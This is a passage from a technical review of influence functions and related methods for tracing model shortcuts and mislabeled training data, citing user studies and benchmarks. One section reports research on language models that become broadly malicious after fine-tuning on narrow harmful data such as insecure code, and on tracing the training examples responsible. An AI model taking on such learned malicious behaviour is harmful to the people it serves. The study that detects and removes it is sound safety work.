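In these experiments, the researchers counted a pattern in the top examples as a success if it looked like the shortcut they had in mind. Sindlinger and colleagues set a stricter test, using retraining to establish where the model had learned each property. They found all the sentences they could with a particular grammatical feature, then trained one language model with those sentences in its training data and another without them.

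The queries were pairs of sentences, one correct and one incorrect, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". Sindlinger and colleagues kept only the pairs for which the full model chose the correct sentence and the model trained on the reduced data did not. With their largest training set, removing the relevant training data lowered accuracy on sentences like these from 75.0% to 49.9%, which is no better than guessing. The full model had learned to choose between "himself" and "herself" mainly from the removed sentences.

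They then checked how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences contained the feature. The table gives the averages for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens.

| Feature | Example | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifier after "there" | There are few cars | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Word that needs a negation or similar context | I'm not playing anymore | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
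| Word order in "which" questions | Which girls ran? | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Reflexive pronoun | The boy hurt himself | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

Of the influence methods, K-FAC, which models the curvature in the most detail, did best on all four features. But typically only three of its top ten sentences for a reflexive pronoun contained one. Word matching with BM25 scored 100% on that feature, about matched the best influence method on the "which" questions, and did worse on the other two. If a single word marks the pattern, a text search may find the relevant training examples more reliably than influence scores do.

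Some of the apparent misses may be correct. The filter for unusual "which" questions had a precision and recall of only 62% in a manual check, so the percentages in that row are rough. The negation row is based on only 33 queries. All the results come from small models, with a single training run per setting. Grammatical features resemble shortcuts in that each is a property shared by many training examples, but they are not shortcuts.

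The query's gradient reflects everything that affects its loss, including its subject, length and format as well as the property of interest. A training example can therefore get a high influence score by matching the query in subject, length or format, even if it doesn't share that property.

This was especially clear when Sindlinger and colleagues tested facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France. For the model trained on general text, at most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, and for a model trained on Wikipedia, at most 26% did. When they examined K-FAC's results for the Wikipedia model more closely, they found that 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one half, for example Paris but not France. Such sentences are far more common than those that mention both. Even without stating the fact, they may also have helped the model answer by making "Paris"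 a likely word. Similarly, "the boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun but could help a model learn that "boy" goes with "himself".

A shared format alone can also distort the scores. In the experiments with invented facts described earlier, Yu and colleagues added documents that copied the format of the queries but described something irrelevant. TRAK, which had retrieved about 90% of the right documents when there was one per fact, then retrieved almost none. Yu and colleagues also found that the evidence for a fact was concentrated in a few words, so a score averaged over the whole document could hide it. This is another reason to examine training examples word by word.

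Sindlinger and colleagues reduced the problem by subtracting each training sentence's score for the incorrect sentence from its score for the correct one. This largely cancels out what the two sentences have in common. The figures in the table come from these differences. For reflexive pronouns and words that need a negation, scores for the correct sentence alone were not good enough. A developer could try the same with a shortcut by comparing the scores for an X-ray before and after editing out the drain. As with the patch on the ship, this works only for a feature the developer already suspects.

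### Asking about a concept instead of an answer

Another way to keep irrelevant details out of the scores is to replace the loss on a single query with a measure of how strongly the query activates a concept inside the model. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach because, it argues, the loss favours training examples that resemble the query on the surface.

The concept is a direction $v$ in the model's internal activations. Researchers can find one by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to separate activations with and without the concept. If $a(q)$ stands for the model's activations on the query, the score becomes

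$$I_v(z, q) = \nabla_\theta\big(v\cdot a(q)\big)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z;\,\theta)$$

This formula differs from the usual one only in the query's gradient, which is the gradient of an activation instead of a loss. As a result, training examples that strengthen the concept get negative scores, and removing them should weaken the concept in the model's response.

Kowal and colleagues tested this on language models that become broadly malicious after training on narrow sets of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice. Half of each dataset was harmless and half was harmful. They ranked the examples by how much they estimated each one strengthened a concept they call "evil", removed the top ones, retrained the model and had another language model rate its behaviour. In all four datasets, removing examples by concept influence reduced the malicious behaviour more than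 removing them by ordinary influence scores. Training only on the top-ranked examples of insecure code raised the rating about tenfold compared with training on the whole dataset.

The researchers also tried to automate the search for what the top examples share, because they warn that people who read through such examples can miss patterns or see what they expect to see. They grouped the training data using a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into many features that people can often interpret. For a violent answer to a question about revenge, ordinary influence scores led to features such as legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences, while concept influence led to historical oppression, conspiracy theories and criminality. The second list is clearly closer to the concept, partly because the researchers had specified the concept in advance.

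Scoring 1,000 examples took about 20 minutes with either kind of influence score, not counting the curvature calculation. Measuring how strongly each example activated the concept took 57 seconds. The faster method gave competitive results when the training data resembled the test questions, but sometimes failed completely when the data differed from them, as with a dataset of mathematical mistakes.

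A concept-based score could help a developer who suspects that chest drains are the shortcut and can train a probe to detect them. It would be much less useful to a developer with no idea what the shortcut is, because they wouldn't know which concept to specify. Kowal and colleagues studied harmful behaviour, so it is still unclear whether the method would find the examples behind a classifier's shortcut.

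### Searching for the pattern directly

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) looks for shortcuts in text classifiers without ranking training examples. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a rule, a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. A program then runs each rule on the training set and calculates how strongly the pattern is associated with each label. The method keeps a rule only if the association is statistically significant in one part of the data and again in another.

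A correlation in the data does not prove that the classifier uses it, so UNMASK tests the classifier in two further steps. It first looks at examples that contain the pattern but don't have the label that usually goes with it. If the classifier relies on the pattern, it should predict the usual label too often for these examples. One language model then edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer, and a second one checks the edits. The rule linking the pattern to the usual label passes if the edits significantly lower the probability that the classifier gives to that label.

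From 5,000 MNLI examples, this process selected ten rules, including versions of the word-overlap shortcut and the use of negation in the hypothesis. The system was not told to look for these, though the training data of the language model that proposed the rules may have included descriptions of them. BERT relied on nine of the ten rules, and RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive pre-training, relied on six. Neither model relied on a rule that combined "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. A search of the data alone would have reported this rule as a problem, because it was strongly associated with contradiction, with an odds ratio of 10.

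Ravuru and Srivastava also used the verified rules to rebalance the training data. The best rebalancing method raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from about 52% to 65%.

For tracing a shortcut, a rule has an advantage over a list of influential examples because it can find every training example that contains the pattern. Leave-one-out scores are least informative when many examples teach the same thing, as with the duplicate photographs and the drain X-rays. A rule becomes more reliable in that case because more examples give better statistics.

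In a manual check, 94 of 100 edits preserved the correct answer, but an edit can also change features of a text other than the pattern it targets. When several patterns occur together, UNMASK often removes them all, so the measured effect may be larger than the effect of any single pattern.

UNMASK can also find only shortcuts that can be written as rules about the text. Ravuru and Srivastava say it misses those based on topic or style, for example. It found no shortcuts that BERT relied on in two sentiment datasets, one of them IMDB. They consider this correct because the rules it tested were mostly about sentiment words, which are part of the task. But Pezeshkpour and colleagues had flipped a third of BERT's predictions on selected IMDB reviews by reversing the ratings, so a dataset can still contain shortcuts when UNMASK finds none.

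## Whether people shown influential examples notice a shortcut

Han and colleagues found the word-overlap shortcut in influential examples partly because they already knew about it. A developer who takes over someone else's model may not know what to look for. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer whose network should detect arthritis in knee X-rays but relies on a hospital tag in the images. They used computational measures and a study with 200 people to test whether explanations would help her notice the tag.

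### Networks with a planted shortcut

Adebayo and colleagues used X-rays of children's hands sorted into five age groups, knee X-rays sorted into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They planted a shortcut by altering the training images of one class, such as the hands of children before puberty. They added a text tag, added stripes, or blurred the background. The tag and the stripes are easy to see, but the blur is not.

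To check whether a network relied on the shortcut, the researchers added it to images that lacked it and that the network had not assigned to the altered class. They then counted how often the prediction switched to that class. If it switched more than 85% of the time, they labeled the network faulty. To count as sound, a network had to stay below 10% for every class and all three shortcuts.

### How 200 people rated the models

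The participants rated how likely they were to recommend each dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The group included 51 machine-learning researchers or practitioners and 52 people with no knowledge of the field. Adebayo and colleagues warned a randomly chosen half of the participants about possible shortcuts.

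A control group saw only the model's predictions. The other participants also saw one of three kinds of explanation: the most influential training images, saliency maps, or concept scores. A concept score measures how strongly a class prediction responds to a feature the user chose to test, such as floppy ears or a tag. The table gives the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
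|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Saliency maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Among people who had no warning, those who saw influential images gave both models a median rating of 3, compared with 4 in the control group. Both differences were statistically significant. The images therefore made people more cautious but did not help them tell the faulty model from the sound one. The warning did not help either, since the median was still 3 for both models.

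With saliency maps and concept scores, the faulty model's median was a point lower than the sound model's. Adebayo and colleagues do not count a median of 3 as a conclusive rejection. By that standard, only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the faulty model. This is probably because each score is labeled with the name of its concept, so someone who already suspects a tag needs to infer little more when they see a high score for "tag".

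The one-point differences may not mean much. In the control group, people who had been warned gave the faulty model a higher median than the sound one, although they saw only predictions. Medians also don't show how spread out the answers were. If half of a group chose 1 and the other half chose 5, the median would be 3, the same as if everyone had been unsure.

A rating also does not show whether the person noticed the shortcut. Someone might give a 3 because they spotted a tag in several training images, or because the images confused them. The study used only one task, and people might examine a medical model more carefully than a dog classifier. A radiologist might recognise that a tag has nothing to do with a child's age, or might be so used to tags that they ignore them.

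The biggest limitation is that the influence scores came from a simplified copy of each network. Adebayo and colleagues summarised the activations in all of a network's layers as 1,000 numbers per image, then trained a logistic regression on those numbers to imitate the network. The copies' outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the originals', and the influence rankings had average rank correlations of 0.88 with representer points and 0.76 with TracIn. That is fairly close agreement, but the earlier calculation for top-ten lists showed that two rankings with a correlation of 0.9 can still have quite different top entries. Without retraining, nobody can tell whether participants failed to learn from accurate lists or were shown poor ones.

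### Why a faulty model's list can look better

For the computational part, Adebayo and colleagues measured what share of the top training images came from the query's class. This is similar to the identical class test that Hanawa and colleagues proposed for plausible explanations. For every shortcut tested, the share was higher for the faulty models than for the sound ones when the query contained the shortcut.

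This is probably because only one class had the shortcut in its training images. Suppose the query is a tagged hand from a child before puberty. A sound model might draw on hands from neighbouring age groups, because bones change gradually. A model that relies on the tag would draw mainly on tagged hands, which all have the same label as the query. A reviewer who expects a good explanation to show examples from the query's class would therefore trust the faulty model more.

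When the query did not contain the shortcut, a statistical test found no difference between the faulty and sound models, so a developer who looked only at ordinary images might get no warning. However, this measure considers only the class of each training image, so it would miss a list full of tagged images if their classes were the same as before. An ordinary query can sometimes reveal a shortcut. For example, Bacha and George found training images with a red square by using a sheep image without one as the query.

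Adebayo and colleagues advise developers to use a query that contains the suspected shortcut, but the engineer in their example does not suspect any shortcut.

Saliency maps can suggest that a model relies on a shortcut when it doesn't. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps for dog photographs with a tag against an ideal map that marked only the tag. With SmoothGrad, the method they used in the user study, the similarity was 0.76 for faulty models and 0.73 for sound ones, on a scale where 1 means identical. A user who saw the tag highlighted could not tell whether the model relied on it.

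Cardozo, Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that existing ways of evaluating whether explanations reveal shortcuts have serious weaknesses, and that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts. They called for new techniques that make better use of the information in explanations. Their objection is reasonable for measures such as the share of same-class images, but it does not explain why the 200 participants failed to distinguish the models.

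### Planted words in film reviews

Pezeshkpour and colleagues set a more direct test, in which people had to name the shortcut. They planted words in the IMDB film reviews and trained a model on the altered data. They used three kinds of shortcut:

- **Adjectives:** They inserted one of six neutral adjectives, such as "cinematic" or "bizarre", into positive reviews.
- **First names:** They replaced the names in positive reviews with one of six common ones, such as Jacob or Emma.
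- **Pronouns:** They kept male pronouns only in positive reviews and female pronouns only in negative ones, and replaced the rest with "they", "them" or "their".

In the test reviews, the planted words no longer indicated whether a review was positive, so a model that relied on them would make mistakes.

Nine graduate students who had worked with similar models each completed three tasks. Each task had a different shortcut, a different kind of explanation, and ten misclassified reviews. The students could also type in their own text and see how the model classified it. The researchers told them that the shortcuts were links between a review's sentiment and particular words, so they knew what kind of fault to look for.

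| Explanation | Accuracy in naming the shortcut | Texts tried on the model | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training reviews | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Important words marked in the test review | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Important words marked in influential training reviews | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

An accuracy of 3.7% is close to complete failure. If accuracy means the share of planted words found, the average would be 3.7% if one student found two of the six words and eight found none. Pezeshkpour and colleagues report that most people who saw only the influential reviews gave up early. They still spent almost as long as those who saw words marked in the test review, but tried less than a third as many texts. They may have spent the time reading without forming a guess worth testing.

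The planted words were easy to miss because film reviews can run to hundreds of words and the adjective shortcut used six different words. Someone reading the influential reviews might see "cinematic" in one and "mysterious" in another, both normal words in a film review. The students nearly always knew which label a planted word went with, so noticing the words was the difficult part.

A study with nine students can reveal a large problem but is too small to compare similar methods. If one student had found all the planted words instead of none, a method's average would have risen by 11 percentage points. The two kinds of highlighting differ by 15 points, less than two such students would add, so the difference could easily be chance. The gap between influential reviews alone and either kind of highlighting is harder to attribute to chance, because every student tried all three explanations.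 But the researchers paired methods with shortcuts at random, so one method could have been paired more often with an easier shortcut.

The test also suited highlighting because each shortcut was a set of single words that could appear in the misclassified reviews. Highlighting would probably help less with an abstract pattern such as word overlap. The influence scores covered only BERT's last layer, and inaccurate lists of influential examples may have contributed to the poor result, as they may have in the dog-breed study.

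### One expert correcting a language model

Influential examples may be more useful to someone who already knows the shortcut and wants to repair the model. Zylberajch, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021) tested this in *HILDIF* with a BERT model that was trained on MNLI and relied on the word-overlap shortcut. The only participant was a person they describe as an expert user.

They chose five queries and found 10 or 20 training pairs for each that should improve the model's answer if given more weight. The expert rated each pair's similarity to the query from 1 (very different) to 5 (very similar), where "similar" meant that both contained the same kind of misleading pattern. For each rating point, a program created ten new versions of the training pair by swapping in synonyms or translating the text into another language and back. The model then trained on these new versions, so original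 pairs with higher ratings had more effect.

The researchers tested the model on HANS pairs that were not entailments, where the original model was almost always wrong. These pairs followed one of three patterns: the hypothesis reuses the premise's words in any order, copies an unbroken run of words, or copies a complete grammatical unit. The table gives accuracy on each pattern with 20 training pairs per query.

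| Version of the model | Any order | Unbroken run | Grammatical unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0% | 1.3% | 5.7% |
| Random queries, no ratings | 2.4% | 3.9% | 17.0% |
| Random queries, expert ratings | 2.1% | 4.2% | 19.2% |
| Chosen queries, no ratings | 3.8% | 4.0% | 32.3% |
| Chosen queries, expert ratings | 20.8% | 18.8% | 41.6% |

The ratings made a clear difference only when the researchers deliberately chose queries containing one of the first two patterns. With random queries, the ratings had almost no effect. Zylberajch and colleagues suggest that most training pairs were then hard to compare with the query because they contained several patterns or none that mattered. For the method to work, someone who knew the shortcut therefore had to choose the queries and rate the examples.

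Even the best version scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Some of the improvement came from the model rejecting entailment more often. For the first pattern, accuracy on true entailments fell from 99.6% to 92.7%. Since HANS has equal numbers of entailment and non-entailment pairs, overall accuracy on that pattern rose from about 50% to 57%.

The experiment is some evidence that an expert can pick out relevant examples from an influence list. But someone who knows that word overlap is the problem could also search the training data for it directly, and Zylberajch and colleagues did not compare their method with that.

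### Studies with people since 2022

No later study appears to have tested whether people can discover a shortcut from influential training examples. AIDE's volunteers, for instance, gave only their opinions of the explanations.

In a 2024 survey that came closer to a debugging task, Nguyen and colleagues gave 31 model developers an interactive mock-up of a debugging tool, with one misclassified bird photograph and one error by a credit-scoring model. The developers chose what the tool should show them, such as the effect of removing or relabeling training examples, and how many examples to display. They had a statistically significant preference for seeing ten examples, the most the tool allowed. Which action they chose depended on what they already thought had caused the error. They did not have to find the true cause, so we cannot tell from the survey whether ten examples would have been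 enough to find it.

*Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues, 2023) describes in more detail the ten interviews that preceded the survey. None of the interviewees knew of training-point explanations. A doctor was curious about training data but said going back and forth with a system was "absolutely unrealistic" in the time available. One developer doubted that a single training example from a large dataset would be informative. These comments come from a small sample of the researchers' contacts, but they suggest that some users would not have time to study a list of training examples.

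Some earlier work aimed instead to increase users' trust in the model. In *Physiological Indicators for User Trust in Machine Learning with Influence Enhanced Fact-Checking*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues let users check training points with different amounts of influence on a prediction. When the goal is to find a shortcut, greater trust is a success only if the model deserves it.

Larger studies of faulty models have used explanations other than training examples. In *Do explanations expose bias?* (2025), people used saliency maps to choose between fair and biased face-recognition models. When the biased model had learned a link between pose and dark skin, they chose the fair model 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance. When the link involved light skin, they chose the biased model 58.1% of the time. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* found that its 713 participants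 gave satisfactory feedback overall on a model's explanations, which were highlighted regions. However, it studied how the order of correct and wrong explanations affected people.

*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* asked 240 people to identify which attributes of an image a model relied on. People who simply compared various images with the model's predictions did better than people who saw concept-based explanations. These images were not influential training examples, but the result suggests that people can work out what a model uses from pictures, perhaps because a varied set lets them compare images with and without an attribute. A list of the ten most influential images may contain only images with the attribute.

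### Whether more accurate scores would help

If the lists in these studies were inaccurate, better attribution methods might produce better results, but no experiment has varied the accuracy of influence scores and measured what people learn from them. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for heatmaps, which mark the important part of an input, in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*.

The study recruited 200 people online and showed them curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes. The AI's decision depended on whether a short stretch of the curve contained an added peak or an added valley. The rest of the curve had random ups and downs of about the same size, so people needed a heatmap to find the right stretch. In four groups, the heatmap overlapped that stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's decisions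 on 20 more without it. Afterwards, they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

| Overlap with the right stretch | Average prediction accuracy | People who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People shown heatmaps with an overlap of 70% or 55% did significantly worse than those shown fully correct heatmaps, and barely better than the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. The difference between 100% and 85% overlap was inconclusive. Inaccurate explanations can therefore prevent people from learning what a model does, but further errors make little difference once an explanation is bad enough.

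Even with fully correct heatmaps, only 23 of 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 decisions correctly, and only 12 of those 23 described the right pattern. The heatmaps showed people where to look, but they still had to work out that the peaks and valleys mattered.

The reader of an influence list has even more to work out, because even a perfect list would show only which training examples mattered, not which part of each one to look at. Consistent with this, the students did much better when the important words in the influential reviews were marked. The experiment does not show how accurate a list needs to be, because we cannot convert an overlap of 70% into an accuracy for influence scores.

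More accurate influence scores should help when the list of top examples is mostly noise, as it may have been for Basu and colleagues' ImageNet network. They may help less when the shortcut is common. If hundreds of X-rays contain a chest drain, a method could rank them in the wrong order and still fill the top ten with X-rays that show drains. The reader would still need to notice the drains and realise that they matter.

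Baer and colleagues also found that people were poor judges of their own understanding. Of those who saw the least accurate heatmaps, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. The correlations between people's ratings of the explanations and their prediction accuracy were at most 0.24, averaged over the four groups. This is a reason to be cautious about studies that only ask whether an explanation was helpful.

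The simulated AI always used the right rule for the task, so an accurate heatmap also made sense. When a model uses a shortcut, an accurate explanation shows it doing something wrong, and users might either recognise the fault or dismiss the explanation as a mistake. Baer and colleagues propose testing this by separately varying whether the AI is correct and whether the explanation is correct.

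## Whether people find and correct wrong labels this way

Wrong labels should be easier for people to notice than shortcuts, but most of the evidence depends on assuming a perfect reviewer, like the program that corrected the labels in the label-flipping tests. Real annotators overlook errors, disagree with one another and sometimes replace a correct label with a wrong one.

Changing correct labels to wrong ones does the most damage when wrong labels are rare. Suppose a reviewer checks the top fifth of a ranking of 10,000 examples, and that fifth contains 80% of the wrong labels. Of the labels they check, the reviewer fixes 80% of the wrong ones but also makes 5% of the correct ones wrong. If 10% of all the labels are wrong, the reviewer fixes 640 and introduces 60 new errors. If only 1% are wrong, they fix 64 and introduce 96, so the dataset ends up worse.

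### Fly behaviour and misnamed insects

In *Understanding Classifier Errors by Examining Influential Neighbors* (2015), Kabra, Robie and Branson proposed showing users the training examples with the most influence on a misclassified query, so that they could check the labels. Kabra and colleagues measure an example's influence by changing its label instead of removing it, and comparing the predictions for the query from models trained with the positive and negative labels. Retraining for every example would take too long, so they use an approximation for boosting, a method that combines the votes of many simple rules. If most of the rules treat two examples alike, relabeling one will probably change the prediction for the other.

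The scores can also point to causes other than wrong labels. If no training example has much influence on the query, the training set probably lacks similar examples. If many correctly labeled examples of both classes influence it, the model may lack the features it needs to tell the classes apart.

Kabra and colleagues first tried the method on their own labels for videos of fruit flies. They had labeled frames in which a fly turned its body after stopping, then realized that their definition had drifted and that very similar movements had opposite labels. When they looked up a misclassified frame, they usually found a mislabeled example among the 20 closest training examples. They removed 95 of their 2,854 labeled examples and added 125 new ones.

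They then labeled new frames on which the old and corrected classifiers disagreed, and the corrected classifier was right on about 80% of them. This is a clear improvement on the disputed frames, but the test did not measure how much overall accuracy rose, and some of the improvement may come from the added examples. The people who judged the new frames had also just revised the definition.

Kabra and colleagues ran a second test on the insect photographs in ImageNet. Misclassified images and their closest training examples showed that annotators had often labeled ladybugs as leaf beetles and damselflies as dragonflies. The researchers sorted the "leaf beetle" images by their closeness to the ladybug images, and the "dragonfly" images by their closeness to the damselfly images. A volunteer with insect expertise then relabeled the images in that order. The real ladybugs and damselflies were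 mostly near the top.

Sorting by the model's predictions on held-out images worked almost as well. Kabra and colleagues argue that their method's main advantage is that it can show a reviewer related examples as context. They did not test whether this context helps the reviewer decide.

### Questioning a pair of labels

*Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations* (Teso, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2021) made such a comparison part of the labeling process. Its system, CINCER, handles examples that arrive one at a time and may be mislabeled, such as a handwritten digit labeled "1".

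1. CINCER compares the probabilities that the model gives to its own prediction and to the new label. If the model gives "7" a probability of 0.7 and "1" a probability of 0.2, the gap is 0.5. The experiments used a threshold of 0.2, so CINCER treats this label as suspicious. It accepts labels with a smaller gap.
2. It searches the training images labeled "7" for a counter-example, the one whose removal would most increase the probability of "1" for the new digit.
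3. The annotator sees both images and can relabel either or both.
4. CINCER retrains the model on the corrected data and moves on to the next example.

If the training image really shows a 7, the new label is probably wrong. If it shows a 1 mislabeled as a 7, it may be why the model gave a correct label a low probability, and correcting the training image's label should prevent similar mistakes.

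CINCER uses an influence function to find the counter-example without retraining. For the usual classification loss, the gradient of a label's probability $p$ is $-p$ times the gradient of its loss. Since $p$ is the same for every candidate, the counter-example is the most harmful training example when the new digit is the query.

Teso and colleagues found that the usual influence calculation gave unstable rankings, partly because they stopped training early and partly because wrong labels distort the Hessian. They replaced the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix. To calculate it, they take the gradient for every label the model could assign to each training input, multiply each gradient by itself to form a matrix, and average these matrices, weighted by the model's own probabilities. The result never has negative curvature. The calculation doesn't use the recorded labels, so a wrong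 label can affect the matrix only through what the model has learned from it. They recommend a version that covers only the network's last layer.

The tests of CINCER used five datasets, including census records, breast cancer measurements and handwritten digits, with a random 20% of the training labels wrong. CINCER cleaned 33% to 80% more examples than two alternatives, one that asked the annotator to recheck only the new label and one that deleted the counter-example if the annotator confirmed the new label. It found about 75% of the mislabeled examples, compared with about 50% for the other methods, and about 5% of its questions involved only correct labels. Choosing the nearest training example as the counter-example, instead of the most influential one, produced less accurate models.

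The annotator answered a similar number of questions under every method, but had to judge two labels for each CINCER question and only one for each question from the simplest alternative. Part of CINCER's advantage therefore comes from the annotator's extra work.

Teso and colleagues report no human participants, so the annotator was presumably a program that restored the original labels. A person shown the new image and the training image might respond differently. If the training image is the mislabeled one, it can make the new label look wrong, and an annotator who trusts it could change a correct label. The label errors were also random. Teso and colleagues suggest that systematic errors would require checking several counter-examples, because a whole group of mislabeled examples could make the same correct label look wrong.

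### What people notice when labels are visible

In a 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people whether they would recommend selling various dog-breed classifiers. More than 80% had some experience with machine learning, and everyone received a short guide to the breeds. Participants saw photographs with the model's predictions and one of three kinds of saliency map, then rated their answer from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

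The researchers trained one classifier on completely randomised labels. Participants gave it median ratings of 1, 2 and 1 for the three kinds of map, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for a sound classifier. They overwhelmingly said they had relied on the predictions, not the maps. They were less decisive about a classifier that relied on the background, giving it medians of 2, 2 and 3. Its predictions were probably mostly right, because the test photographs had the same backgrounds as the training images.

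These participants judged predicted labels, not training labels, but people can judge the labels in a list of training examples in a similar way. Anyone who knows dogs can see that a pug labeled "beagle" is wrong, without understanding why the example was influential. In the later 200-person study of shortcuts, the training images had correct labels, so participants could not find the shortcut by reading the labels.

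Training labels may even reveal more than predictions when only some of the labels are wrong. Adebayo and colleagues trained a bird-and-dog classifier with 10% of its labels flipped, and it still classified 88% of the test images correctly. Someone who looked at a handful of predictions might see nothing wrong, although the training set contained about 860 wrong labels. An influence list could show some of these, but the participants never saw such a list.

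### How often people confirm a suspected error

The best evidence on real annotators comes from a crowd check of labels flagged by confident learning rather than by influence scores. Northcutt and colleagues showed each flagged example to five paid online workers, who chose between the recorded label, the label the algorithm suggested, both and neither. The page also showed typical examples of the two classes, much as CINCER shows a counter-example. The researchers counted a label as an error if fewer than three of the five workers thought it was right.

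The table gives the results for five of the datasets as shares of the flagged labels that workers checked.

| Dataset | Labels checked | Counted as errors | Majority chose the suggested label | No majority for any answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 100 | 15% | 10% | 2% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 275 | 20% | 7% | 12% |
| ImageNet photographs | 5,440 | 54% | 26% | 11% |
| IMDB film reviews | 1,310 | 55% | 13% | 42% |
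| Newsgroup posts | 93 | 88% | 24% | 46% |

Across all ten datasets, workers confirmed an average of 51% of the flags. The highest rate was 90%, for a set of sound recordings. A reviewer who accepted every flag would have changed many labels that the workers considered correct. One such label was "airplane," for a photograph that showed the runway from inside the cockpit.

Rejecting a label is easier than agreeing on a replacement. On ImageNet, a majority of workers chose the label the algorithm suggested for only about half of the confirmed errors. In many of the others, workers thought that both the original and suggested labels applied, or that neither did. For three quarters of the film reviews counted as errors, no answer had a majority. A single annotator would have given each of these reviews a definite label, but another might well have chosen a different one.

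Northcutt and colleagues acknowledge that even unanimous corrections were sometimes wrong. The workers also checked only flagged examples, so we cannot tell how often they would have rejected correct labels on unflagged ones.

### When a label needs an expert

The results of the dog-breed study may not apply to medical images. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people may not rely on a model's predictions when they lack the knowledge to judge them. People can also lack the knowledge to judge training labels. A developer without medical training who sees a chest X-ray labeled "no pneumothorax" cannot tell whether the label is wrong, even if it is at the top of the list.

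A pair of examples could partly help, because someone who does not know which label is right can still see that the two labels conflict. Kabra and colleagues found fly videos whose central frames were virtually identical but had opposite labels. A non-expert could pass such pairs on to an expert instead of asking the expert to review the whole dataset. However, two X-rays that look the same to a developer may differ in a way that a radiologist would notice, just as a biologist noticed the difference between the Saharan viper and the sidewinder.

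The person who debugs a model is often not the person who can judge the labels. A telecommunications developer told Nguyen and colleagues that they could not know whether the model was right and relied on colleagues from the business to tell them. The doctor they interviewed had the relevant knowledge but too little time, and found heat maps on X-rays incomplete. A highlighted area at the base of the lungs did not explain why the model had predicted atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, rather than fluid around the lung. The doctor was interested in seeing similar training cases to decide how far to trust the model, not to correct their labels.

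### Who wants these explanations

Of the ten people in those interviews, six developed models and four used them. The users, who worked in healthcare and human resources, mainly wanted to know when to trust a system and how to ask it better questions. The developers spent much of their time on data and often blamed it for their models' errors. One developer, who worked on autonomous vehicles, thought training-point explanations could save time by identifying faulty data. But only two of the ten people mentioned wrong labels as a cause of errors, while five mentioned missing data or missing labels.

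Nguyen and colleagues' survey of 31 developers also suggests that correcting labels is only one of several uses for a debugging tool. When participants could choose what the mock-up tool should calculate, they chose the effect of giving training examples more weight 39% of the time, removing them 38% of the time, and changing their labels 23% of the time. These differences were not statistically significant, and wrong labels may not have caused the errors participants saw. Many suspected that the training data lacked variety and wanted to collect more.

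Nobody chose to see a single training example. Participants said that a group of examples gave them a better overview and helped them check their own theory about the error. This fits the argument Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues make in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, a November 2026 paper on choosing data for language models, that the "distinctive utility" of attribution is explanation. A ranking helps only with the model it came from, while an explanation of why certain data matter could guide the choice of other data.

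Matlin and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier attempt to make a language model less toxic. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest influence on toxic output reduced toxicity by at most 10%. The scores did not distinguish toxic passages from common words and stray tokens in harmless text. Once the researchers separated the two and penalised small clusters of influential tokens during training, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level.

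They also warn that a pattern people can understand is not necessarily the reason the data mattered, and that attribution should have to outperform less demanding methods given the same total resources. Their paper makes an argument about pre-training and contains no new experiments, but the same standard makes sense for wrong labels. Ranking by loss or confident learning can already identify suspicious labels, so influential examples are worth computing only if they help annotators make better or faster decisions. A direct test would give two groups of annotators the same suspicious labels, show the influential examples to only one group, and compare how many wrong labels each group corrected, how many correct labels it changed to wrong ones, and how long it took.
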